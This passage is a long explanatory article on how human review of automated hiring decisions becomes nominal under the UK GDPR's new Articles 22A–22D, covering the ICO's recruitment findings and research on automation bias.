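# Rubber-stamping and feature creep: how human oversight of automated decisions becomes nominal

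## When a decision with a person in it still counts as automated

Employers, banks, insurers and public bodies use software to sort, score and rank people, and many have a person approve the result. That person's job is to catch the software's mistakes and answer for the outcome. UK data protection law has extra rules for decisions that software makes without real human involvement, but it is not always obvious when those rules apply.

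Suppose a company advertises a job and receives four hundred applications. Its recruitment software gives each candidate a fit score, which may be a number, rank or colour. A hiring manager sees that one candidate has a low score and clicks "reject" without reading the application. The company's records show that the manager rejected the candidate. But only the software's score separated this candidate from those who went through, so it is unclear whether the manager or the software made the decision.

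The legal answer depends on Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation that the UK kept after Brexit. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, breaks the article into three questions in a chapter of its draft guidance for organisations (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026): is a system making a decision about a person, is the decision significant, and is it solely automated?

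If all three answers are yes, the organisation is using automated decision-making (ADM), which means taking a decision about a person, with legal or similarly significant effect, without meaningful human involvement. If a person really takes the decision and uses the system's output as one input, the system is only decision support, and the ADM rules do not apply. The software's sophistication does not matter, and a system with no artificial intelligence can fall under the rules, as the ICO points out in *What is ADM?* (2026), another chapter of the draft.

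### Is there a decision, and is it significant?

The UK GDPR does not define "decision". The ICO reads the word broadly, as a conclusion or outcome that follows some consideration or analysis and that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. This reading excludes the mechanical application of a rule that a person has already set. The ICO's example is a business that accepts some payment cards and refuses others. Someone at the business made the only decision when they listed the accepted cards. The payment system checks each card against that list and evaluates nothing about the customer.

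By contrast, a lettings platform might analyse someone's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords and payment behaviour, and then allow or block a lease on an expensive property. The ICO counts this as a decision by the system because the outcome depends on a judgement about how risky a tenant the person is.

A recruitment cut-off can look like the payment-card case without being one. An employer who tells the software to reject everybody below 60 has certainly set a fixed rule. But the rule operates on a score, and the score is itself an evaluation of the candidate. On the ICO's reasoning the employer has fixed the threshold and left the judging to the system. (Whether a score can already be the decision, when somebody else acts on it, is the problem that the EU's Court of Justice took up in its SCHUFA ruling on credit scoring.)

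Producing a fit score is also profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The statutory definition covers performance at work, economic situation, health, reliability and movements, among other things. Profiling and ADM overlap but are not the same. The ICO gives the example of a hospital whose system sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency. The prediction is profiling, and it becomes ADM when the hospital uses it to set the order of treatment and no one meaningfully reviews it.

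A decision is significant enough to qualify if it has a legal effect on the person or a "similarly significant" one. Refusing a visa or a benefit, setting a tax bill and issuing a fine all have legal effects. Rejecting a job application normally doesn't change a person's legal status, so it has to qualify as similarly significant. The ICO gives recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example of that category, along with the automatic refusal of online credit. A video service's recommendations typically don't qualify.

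The same decision can affect some people significantly and others very little. The ICO advises organisations making decisions at scale to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell the two groups apart. An employer screening applicants has little need for this advice, because screening clearly affects employment opportunities.

### What the reviewer has to do

The manager's case therefore depends on the third question. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Despite the word "solely", this includes decisions in which a person takes part but contributes nothing of substance. The ICO observes that many decisions people think of as automated involve a human at some point, and it asks for involvement that is active and "not just a token gesture".

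It then lists five things the reviewer, the person who is supposed to consider the system's output before it takes effect, should do or have.

The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome. A manager who reads applications carefully after the software has sent the rejection emails does not meet this condition.

The ICO lists the ability to influence the outcome and the discretion and authority to alter the decision as separate criteria for a reviewer, but does not explain how they differ. One plausible reading is that the ability is practical and the authority is organisational. The software's answer would stand if a junior recruiter had a working override button but standing instructions not to use it, or if a director had the right to overrule the score but the software had no function for doing so.

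The reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is a demanding standard for a hiring manager. If the manager cannot tell whether a score of 42 reflects a missing qualification or an unusual CV layout, they have no basis for knowing when to distrust the score.

Finally, the reviewer should take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. The manager in the example plainly fails to do this, because she never opened the application, though she may have had the authority, training and time. It is less clear what the ICO would want beyond opening it. "Data and factors" seems to cover what the system weighed as well as what the candidate wrote, and an employer may find that hard to satisfy if its supplier keeps the scoring factors secret. The ICO also warns that organisations must consider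 how heavily a decision relies on profiling, because profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

Some of these criteria concern what an organisation sets up in advance, and others concern what a reviewer does in each case. An organisation can put authority, training and a working override button in place, and document them, before any candidate applies. Even excellent documentation of this kind is no evidence that a reviewer weighed a particular application.

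The ICO is stricter about timing. It uses "should" for the five criteria, but says organisations "must" ensure that human involvement comes before they apply the decision to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. In one of its examples, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and staff look at a case only when a customer challenges the result. The ICO classes this as lacking meaningful human involvement. Human review on request is one of the law's safeguards for ADM, and offering it afterwards does not turn the original decision into a human one. The ICO took a similar line in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. According to *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, a note by the law firm Hunton, oversight has to amount to more than looking over campaign results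 after the event, and some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the ADM rules.

The reviewer should also apply the criteria to every person, every time. The ICO rules out ad hoc spot checks because the law concerns the decision about each person. If a manager thoroughly reads one application in ten, the other nine candidates have had no review. The organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

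Designing or building a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because the people who do that work finish long before anyone applies for a job and cannot alter what happens to a given applicant. Entering data does not count either. If a person only enters the data and the system decides, the processing still falls under the ADM rules when its effect is significant.

It is harder to say how much human involvement is enough. The ICO gives the example of an employee who receives a warning for lateness. An automated clocking-in system flags that the employee has been late a set number of times, and the HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue the warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, but the example is short and its conclusion depends on what "review" means. If the manager glanced at the screen and issued a warning for every flag, a chart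 of the process would look the same, but the manager's involvement would not be meaningful under the five criteria.

The ICO tells organisations to consider the three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision will probably also look for human involvement in the wrong place. In recruitment, for example, an employer might treat the job offer as the decision. A panel interviews five people, discusses them and chooses one, so that choice is clearly not automated. But the software has already turned down 350 other applicants, and each rejection was a decision that the panel never saw.

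On the ICO's criteria, the rejection in the opening case is automated decision-making, because the manager's click does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The employer is still legally responsible for it, even if it bought the tool from a supplier. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) stresses that the rules apply to the organisation that uses the output to make a decision about someone, whoever built the tool.

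### From Article 22 to Articles 22A–22D

The phrase "token gesture" is older than the present law. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's national data protection regulators, used it in guidelines on automated decisions and profiling adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. It called for oversight by someone who had the authority and competence to change the decision and who would consider all the relevant data. Most of the ICO's five criteria are recognisable in that description. Lawyers who compared the ICO's new draft with its earlier position found continuity on this point. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says human involvement must be active and not tokenistic "as before", and Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* describes the test as the regulator's long-standing view.

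The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) moved the idea of "meaningful human involvement" from regulators' guidance into legislation. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, and the phrase appears in Article 22A. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules on automated decision-making apply only to decisions made from that date.

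The larger change is in what the law allows once a decision counts as ADM. Old Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and in practice it worked as a general prohibition with narrow exceptions. It remains the law in the EU, where *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a comment on a Dutch penalty by the law firm Mills & Reeve, lists contract, legal obligation and consent as the only available grounds. In the UK, an organisation can now also rely on its legitimate interests, a far more flexible basis. The UK regime mostly permits ADM if the organisation puts safeguards in place, but sets tighter limits on decisions that use special category data such as health information.

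This changes what is at stake in the third question. Under the old article, an employer that admitted its software made the decisions was often admitting to something unlawful, so it had a strong reason to name a human as the decision-maker. Now it can often use the same process openly if it tells candidates and lets them challenge the result. An employer therefore gains less than before by falsely claiming that a human decides, but candidates lose just as much, because nobody tells them that they have anything to challenge.

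The guidance is not final. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In the draft's introduction, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the ICO says it will withdraw the previous version only once the new one is ready. The expected date for the final text has been pushed back. An older copy of the ICO's *Technology* page gave spring 2026, Arnold & Porter, writing in August, were expecting it in the summer, and a later version of the *Technology* page gives "Winter 2026". On 13 November 2026 the ICO was still calling its guidance on AI and ADM "forthcoming". The five criteria are therefore the regulator's provisional reading of the statute, and their wording could change, though the core of the test has been stable since 2018.

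Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM, which Arnold & Porter expect to take effect in 2027. The regulations place no new duties on businesses, but the code will carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the ICO will have to have regard to it in enforcement. On 8 October the ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, with ADM as one of six themes. The responses will feed into the code, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026).

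A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions as regulator on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). It still uses the initials ICO.

### How decision support becomes ADM

An organisation can start with real decision support and end up with automated decision-making (ADM) without anyone deciding to switch. This can happen because the reviewer starts to rubber-stamp the tool's output or because the tool gradually gains features.

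Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right for the case, as the manager in the opening example did. She may have read every application in her first week with the software, using the score to decide which to read first, and then stopped by the third month because the scores usually looked sensible and vacancies were piling up. Neither the software nor the written procedure had changed in that time.

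Feature creep is the gradual widening of what a tool does, or of what people use it for, after an organisation has assessed and approved it. Suppose the same company first bought its software to store CVs and book interviews. An update then added a fit score, and somebody later switched on a setting that automatically archives low scorers. The hiring manager may still read every application that reaches her as conscientiously as she did on the first day, but fewer reach her because the software archives some of them first.

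Rubber-stamping changes what the person does, while feature creep changes what the tool does, so an audit that looks for one can miss the other. An auditor who inspects only the software won't discover that the reviewers have stopped reading, and one who only watches the reviewers may be impressed by their work and miss that the tool has taken over a stage before they begin.

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) can miss both rubber-stamping and feature creep. The law requires this written assessment of the risks to people before an organisation begins high-risk processing of personal data, and the ICO expects one wherever ADM is likely to create such a risk. But a DPIA written for a CV store contains no analysis of a scoring tool added later, and one that relies on careful human review becomes inaccurate if the reviewers are less careful by the third month. Unless somebody updates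 it, the company will go on believing what it wrote at the start. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026), on the likely effects of the new guidance, refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. When the ICO looked at recruitment, it concluded that many employers using automated tools were probably carrying out ADM, and that several of them were either unaware of it or did not acknowledge it.

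## What the ICO found in automated recruitment

The ICO came to that conclusion after auditing companies that develop recruitment tools and then talking to employers that used such tools. It found that the developers had designed their products only to support human recruiters. Most of the employers said that people made the decisions, but in many cases the ICO disagreed.

### What the developers intended

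Between August 2023 and May 2024, ICO auditors examined organisations that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting candidates. The organisations took part voluntarily. At each one, the auditors interviewed privacy and technical staff and read policies, procedures, design documents, system specifications and management information. Some tools scored CVs and written answers. Others rated candidates on games and psychometric tests, or predicted personality from how they spoke in video interviews.

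The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (November 2024) reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The developers accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. Many of the recommendations were unrelated to who makes the decision. The auditors found, for example, that some tools collected far more personal data than they needed and some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from a name. Sapia.ai, a vendor that took part, writes in *ICO Recommendations for AI Tools in Recruitment* that it stopped inferring such data from names in late 2023.

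The audits also covered human review, mostly by the developers' own staff rather than by hiring managers. Most developers had staff check some of the AI's outputs, often a sample, to see whether the tool was working properly. Staff were trained in what to check and how to record problems if the review was a formal stage, but informal reviewers typically had no training, and their checks were neither consistent nor thorough. Checking a sample can reveal a faulty model, but it doesn't replace having a recruiter read each application.

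One developer did not check the results of its AI search tool. It relied on recruiters to report candidates who did not fit the vacancy, but it had not made this clear to them and had given them no way to report errors. Other developers looked at the grades that recruiters had changed and tracked the number of changes, which gave them at least some evidence of whether their customers disagreed with the software.

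All the tools in the audits were meant only to support recruiters. Most produced indicative grades or fit scores that a recruiter could consider alongside other factors. The ICO saw that recruiters might still misuse the tools, so it suggested that developers prevent them from advancing or rejecting candidates on fit scores alone, and state the intended use in contracts, marketing and training materials. It also told employers to make sure their managers did not use fit scores to make automated decisions if the tool was not designed for that.

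A sentence in a contract cannot do much to stop a hiring manager from clicking "reject", though. The auditors had examined developers, not hiring departments, so they could warn about this use of fit scores but could not find out how common it was. (They also found that developers had seldom updated their DPIAs after launch, so the paperwork was an unreliable guide too.)

### What the employers said

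The second exercise ran from March 2025 to January 2026, and the ICO published the results on 31 March 2026 as *Recruitment rewired*. Its *Introduction*, the chapter on method, explains how the ICO chose whom to contact. Staff looked for employers by searching the web and reading customer case studies on the websites of more than ten tool providers. They checked those employers' privacy notices and careers pages for signs of ADM, then chose employers to cover a range of sectors, tool providers and stages of recruitment.

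The ICO wrote to 37 employers. Taking part was voluntary, though the ICO reserved the right to act if it found serious non-compliance. It held video meetings with 16 employers and corresponded with the other 21 by email. Some employers demonstrated their tools from both the candidate's and the recruiter's side. The ICO also received privacy notices, DPIAs, equality and security assessments, and records of data processing.

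Most of the employers thought the ADM rules probably didn't apply to them. The ICO decided that 16 of the 37 were likely to be using ADM on candidates. It wrote to those 16 with its reasons and recommendations, and sent general advice to the rest.

Sixteen out of 37 is 43%, but the share of all British employers that use ADM in recruitment is presumably much lower, because the ICO sought out employers that were likely to use automated tools. The ICO saw no clear evidence of ADM at the other 21, but it did not rule it out. A few of the employers it contacted had stopped using automated recruitment altogether.

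The ICO's wording varies. It writes in its executive summary that "many" employers are likely to be relying on solely automated decisions, and in its *Key findings* that "some" may have wrongly classed their tools as decision support. The chapter on human involvement has no such qualification, so a reader could take it to mean that nearly all the employers had misclassified their tools. The count of 16 is the safest version to rely on, and it fits the phrase "many of the employers we spoke to".

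The ICO says its findings come from voluntary engagement and not from "an audit or investigation". Its list of the material it received includes no interviews with hiring managers and no logs of which applications they opened. It says it frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates, but doesn't describe that evidence, which may have come from employers' own explanations or from watching the tools in use. Employers' explanations would still be useful evidence, since an employer has little reason to tell its regulator that managers skip applications when they don't, but access logs would be far better.

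The ICO's report describes how organisations arrange their hiring, and the harms it mentions are potential ones. The ICO did not name any employer or tool. It also did not study outcomes, so the report contains no cases of people whom a tool wrongly rejected and no comparison of the candidates managers reviewed with those they skipped.

The talks ended before the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026, so the rejections that employers described fell under the stricter old Article 22. Many employers named consent or contract as their lawful basis for automated recruitment, but the ICO thinks neither is likely to be appropriate in most recruitment. This makes it doubtful that all 16 acted lawfully under the old rules. The ICO does not draw this conclusion, and it deliberately did not ask about lawful basis in its first letters because the law was about to change.

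### From the dashboard to the rejection

Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before any recruiter had met the candidate. They used them for jobs with many applicants, and for graduate or early-career roles where a CV may not reveal much. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate places and asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to take a personality assessment. The company will have to turn down about 9,900 people however well the assessment works. The ICO found the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting people.

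The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the central chapter of the report, describes how a fit score usually reaches a manager. The recruiter first decides which characteristics suit the job, such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and gives them weights. Candidates then fill in a written application or take a skills test. Algorithms analyse the answers and use those weights to assign a score. The scores normally appear on a dashboard, where the hiring manager is supposed to review them and manually select who goes to the next stage.

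Employers cited that manual selection when they argued that a person was deciding. This may well be true for the candidates selected. But a manager with a long list starts with the highest scores and may find enough good candidates long before reaching the bottom. The ICO found that managers were rubber-stamping the scores of lower-scoring candidates or, in some cases, not intervening at all. The score therefore determined the order in which managers read applications and also the outcome for candidates whose applications they never read. Employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this when they received many applications.

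In an ICO case study, an employer uses a tool that labels each candidate red, amber or green. The recruiting manager can see the label and open a copy of the candidate's answers to the tool's questions. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice prioritises the green candidates, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that each is a solely automated decision.

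This employer had got a good deal right. The manager had been trained, could open the candidates' answers and, it seems, was free to disagree with the tool, but didn't use any of this for the red candidates. The training was perhaps also weaker than it sounds, because a manager could follow an instruction to review all the *scores* by looking down a column of colours. The law firm Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* also tells employers that the hiring manager must review all scores, but adds that the manager must exercise real influence over the decision. Without that addition, the manager in the case study could claim to have complied.

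The ICO doesn't say whether amber candidates have had a human decision. By its reasoning, that depends on whether the manager reads and weighs a candidate's answers or rejects the candidate without looking at them.

In the contrasting example, an equally powerful tool analyses candidates' responses to interview questions and ranks them by suitability. This time a recruiter reviews all the scores and profiles, including the responses, and weighs up the tool's recommendations before deciding whether to progress or reject each person. The recruiter can also consult other material, such as CVs. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, so the ADM rules do not apply.

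The ICO's conclusion depends on how the recruiter used the software, so the two employers could have bought the same product. The ICO does not say how many people applied in the contrasting example, or how long the recruiter spent on each. The recruiter's task would be an ordinary week's work with forty applicants, but it is hard to imagine with 10,000. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour and so "necessarily and logically" reduce human involvement.

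### Two candidates under different rules

In the colour-coded case, two applicants for the same job can, oddly, get different kinds of decision. Suppose Asha and Ben apply on the same day and take the same test. Asha's label is green, and the manager reads her answers, thinks about them and invites her to an interview. Ben's label is red, and the manager clicks "reject" after a glance. Asha's invitation is a human decision that the tool supported, but Ben's rejection is ADM.

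The employer therefore owes Ben the ADM safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR. It must give him information about the decision, let him make representations, provide human intervention and let him contest the outcome. It does not owe Asha these safeguards for her invitation, although general data protection law covers both Ben and Asha.

The test for meaningful human involvement applies to each decision about a person. The ICO acknowledges that some applications in a single process may receive such involvement while others do not.

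The rule is hard for an employer to follow. The employer has to write its privacy notice before anyone applies, when it cannot know whose answers a busy manager will skip. It may not be able to tell afterwards either, because a record of who clicked "reject" looks the same whether the manager spent ten minutes on the application or one second. The ICO says employers must be consistent and either make sure that someone really considers every candidate or apply the ADM safeguards.

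Ben is worse off than either set of rules intends. No human considered his application, because his score was low, and he gets no safeguards, because the employer thinks a human did. The ICO found that employers that did not recognise their ADM had not put the specific safeguards in place. Their privacy notices often gave only general information about the tools, or referred candidates to a third party's privacy policy. Candidates could tell from taking the test that the employer was using software, but most notices did not explain how the score might affect them.

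Many employers had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and asking a person to intervene, and the ICO regards these as a good basis to build on. Ben could perhaps have used one, but he would first have needed a reason to suspect that nobody had read his answers.

### Taking one hiring process through the test

The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, a short chapter of use cases, describes an employer whose hiring process has several points at which candidates can drop out. Applicants take a personality test, play a behaviour game or complete a written interview with a chatbot, or the employer uses an AI tool to assess their written applications. The hiring manager has chosen the desired personality types, behaviours or skills in advance, and the tool calculates an overall fit score.

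The tool rejects everyone who scores below a minimum pass mark and sends them a pre-written email. This is clearly automated decision-making (ADM), because nobody considers the rejection before it takes effect and the manager's earlier choice of traits does not count as human involvement.

The tool then ranks the candidates who passed. Managers offer interviews to those at the top, and a manager rejects the rest by hand without considering every application. Although a person issues these rejections, the ICO still classes them as ADM because they lack meaningful human involvement.

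If an employer fills twenty interview places from the top of a software-ranked list, candidate 21 goes unread because of the software's evaluation, and so loses out through automated profiling. The employer might reply that it found twenty good people and had no more places, and that recruiters did much the same with piles of paper applications. That reply has some force, but applications at the bottom of an unsorted pile went unread by chance. The ICO adds that where several candidates have similar qualifications and experience, a person should decide whom to interview, though that person may consider the software's recommendations.

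A hiring manager then interviews the remaining candidates face to face and appoints or rejects them. That decision is not solely automated, but the earlier rejections still count as ADM. An employer may truthfully say that "a person always makes the final hiring decision" while using ADM twice earlier in the process.

### Why "kill questions" fall outside the rules

Some application forms begin with yes-or-no questions about essential requirements, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, holds a required qualification or belongs to the necessary professional body. Employers call these "kill questions" because the software immediately rejects anyone who gives a wrong answer, without a recruiter seeing the form.

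The ICO places this outside the ADM rules, even though no human is involved, because the software is only applying a fixed rule that a person has already made, as with the shop that accepts only certain payment cards. It doesn't analyse or evaluate the applicant, so in the ICO's view the outcome is not a "decision" and the question of who reviewed it doesn't arise.

A pass mark requires the software to evaluate the candidate and produce a score, whereas for a kill question it only reads the "no" that the applicant typed.

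The line is clear for a work permit but less clear for the other "qualifications or skills considered a requirement for the role" that the ICO's description includes. If an applicant ticks a box for "I can drive", the software only applies a rule to that answer. If the software infers from a CV whether the applicant can manage a team, it is analysing the person, and the exception should no longer apply. The ICO's use case covers only questions that applicants answer themselves, but it sets no limit on how many an employer may ask. An employer could perhaps move much of its screening into yes-or-no questions and reject large numbers of people without triggering the ADM rules.

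The law firm Edwin Coe tells employers in *AI and recruitment* that the rules on automated decisions very likely apply to them if a tool filters out candidates before a human sees their application. This is a sensible warning about scoring tools, but it omits the ICO's exception for kill questions, which also filter out candidates before a human sees their application.

### Why surveys cannot show how common this is

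The ICO supports its findings with a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks. Of the 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals surveyed, 37% reportedly automated rejections entirely (the number is unrelated to the 37 employers in the ICO's own study). Zinc does business in the market it surveyed, and the ICO cites the survey through a trade magazine. It is also hard to know what the respondents meant, since some may have been thinking of kill questions, which are not ADM, or of software that sends the rejection email after a recruiter has decided. The figure suggests that full automation of rejections is not rare, but it cannot show how often fit scores determine the outcome.

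By contrast, the ICO's draft impact assessment for its new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a 2024 government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data reported using ADM. The share was 10% among large businesses (250 or more employees). These figures cover all uses of ADM, not only recruitment.

The ICO notes there that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" because a process counts as ADM only if it has no meaningful human involvement. It infers that reported ADM is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in the same month, found that employers used the "decision support" label for processes in which some candidates received no meaningful consideration. If the label is often wrong in recruitment, a survey that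 relies on it may be measuring how businesses see their own processes rather than how much ADM they use.

The figures on checking have the same problem. According to another government study that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI say they check its outputs, 67% report significant checking, and only 2% report no oversight at all. The study covers AI use in general, much of which involves no decisions about people. If the employer in the colour-coded case had taken part, it would have truthfully said that its managers check the tool's outputs. It might well have reported significant checking, because they study the green candidates carefully, even though they reject red candidates at a glance.

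The person who fills in such a survey usually knows the organisation's policy but may not know what a hiring manager does late in the day with 200 applications left. Even a well-informed respondent has to give one answer for the whole organisation, although the legal test depends on each candidate. Surveying more respondents would not solve either problem.

Surveys also define ADM differently. The impact assessment includes Bank of England figures for 2024, in which 55% of AI applications in UK financial firms involved ADM, but only 2% of the ADM uses were fully autonomous. The second figure would likely be far higher if "ADM" in the survey had meant decisions without meaningful human involvement. The firms were probably counting systems that automate some part of a decision, a much wider category than the one in Article 22A. The ICO's finding comes from a small, selective group of 16 employers,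 but it has an advantage over all these surveys because someone outside the organisation compared its description of the process with at least some evidence of how the process worked.

### Objections and follow-up

Employers have done little to challenge the ICO's reading publicly. In the ICO's news release, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), Keith Rosser of the Better Hiring Institute welcomed the report and hoped that every employer using AI in recruitment would read it. Law firms have largely advised their clients to act on the ICO's view. Blake Morgan accept that shortlisting only the highest scorers is not meaningful involvement. Edwin Coe recommend treating any automated scoring, filtering or ranking as ADM until the employer can establish otherwise. Pannone Corporate remind recruitment businesses in *Making automated decisions during recruitment* that fines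 can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. None of this proves the ICO right, since solicitors writing client briefings have every reason to recommend caution and almost none to recommend a test case.

The most obvious objection is that a tool bought to save reading time may save very little of it if a person has to consider every candidate at every stage. The ICO largely concedes this, but replies that employers can now choose ADM openly and apply the safeguards. Its roundtable included law firms, trade unions, civil society groups and a technology industry body. Participants found it hard to see how an employer could ensure and demonstrate that human involvement was more than token, and they wanted clearer guidance on what would count.

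An employer could also complain of a double standard, since managers skimmed CVs and rejected people in seconds long before fit scores existed, and no special safeguards applied. This is quite a good argument about fairness, because a hasty human rejection may be just as wrong. It is a weaker argument about whether the decision is automated. A manager who skims a CV and dislikes it has still judged the candidate, however poorly, but if the manager sees only the red label, the only assessment of the candidate is the software's.

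The ICO reports that all 16 employers agreed to act on its recommendations and that it has asked them for evidence. The ICO's *Next steps* adds that they have a deadline to improve but doesn't give the date. The ICO also promised to update its draft guidance on recruitment and selection during 2026. In May the ICO (2026) told ministers that its priorities for the following year would include the statutory code on AI and dedicated guidance on agentic AI. The general ADM guidance was still "forthcoming" in late November, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The public follow-up has consisted of letters, undertakings and guidance, apparently without a fine or formal enforcement action against any of the 16.

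The next enforcement effort may come from the EU. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reported on 3 December 2026 that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, has chosen ADM in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. The choice does not bind the ICO, but it affects British companies that recruit under EU law, where restrictions on fully automated hiring decisions remain much tighter, according to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). If a company discovers that its managers have been rubber-stamping red labels, it may be able to fix the problem in the UK by telling candidates and offering them a review, but it may have to stop making decisions this way in Ireland.

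## Why reviewers defer to a score

In the ICO's red, amber and green example, a trained manager still rejected the red candidates at a glance. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. Since 2025 they have also tested for it in CV screening and with advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people in these experiments followed bad advice very closely, but in other studies professionals mostly relied on their own judgment.

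Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a manager rejects a strong candidate because the system labelled him red. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a manager invites a candidate labelled green without noticing that he lacks a required licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring tasks. In most of the recent experiments, researchers plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it, so much more is known about commission than about omission.

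### How a score takes over

Reviewers usually see a score before they see the evidence, as with the coloured label in the ICO's example. People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or verdict they see, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has seen a red label may read a two-year gap in a CV as unreliability, when a green label might have led them to read it as a career break.

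Accepting a score takes less effort than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer more when an output is harder to verify. This fits the explanation Parasuraman and Manzey gave in 2010 after reviewing studies from aviation, medicine and the military. As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises it, they attributed over-reliance to limited attention. People with several tasks give less attention to those the machine seems to be handling.

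Reviewers also learn to stop checking a system that is usually right. If the first fifty scores seem sensible, reading the fifty-first application in full feels like a waste of time. This habit is hard to break in recruitment because a manager seldom finds out what became of the people she rejected, so even a year later she usually can't tell whether a red label was wrong.

Finally, going against the score can feel riskier than following it. A manager who rejects a candidate marked red can cite the score if anyone asks. If she invites the candidate and the hire goes badly, she has to explain why she ignored the warning. This step is plausible, but it has less experimental support than the others.

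### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave people a task like the hiring manager's. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had usable data from 528. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable.

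Participants filled the first vacancy without help. For the other three, they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral for one, moderately biased for one and severely biased for one. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

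Participants who picked three of the four good candidates had to give two places to one group and one to the other. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the White candidates had a 49% chance of getting the extra place when participants worked alone. That chance rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White candidates and fell to 25% when it moderately favoured the others. It was 90% when the AI severely favoured White candidates and 9% when it severely favoured the others. When the bias was moderate, the participants' preferences were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's.

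Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were influenced by them. For high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but the researchers tested this only in an exploratory analysis, and few participants were likely to be professional recruiters.

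These effects are very large, but following the AI didn't lower the quality of the people chosen, because the four good candidates were nearly tied and the AI's recommendation broke the tie. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, and the researchers excluded every trial in which a participant chose that person. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would reject a clearly better candidate because of a tool's recommendation. The volunteers also had little at stake, and the researchers discarded about a third of the trials, some of them because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first group. The result should still worry employers, since many applicants for the same job are nearly equal, and a tool that breaks every tie the same way will produce discrimination even if each choice looks reasonable.

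### Doctors with wrong answers in front of them

Medical trials can test the harder question, because a diagnosis can be right or wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

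The physicians given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% of the participants in both groups did, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

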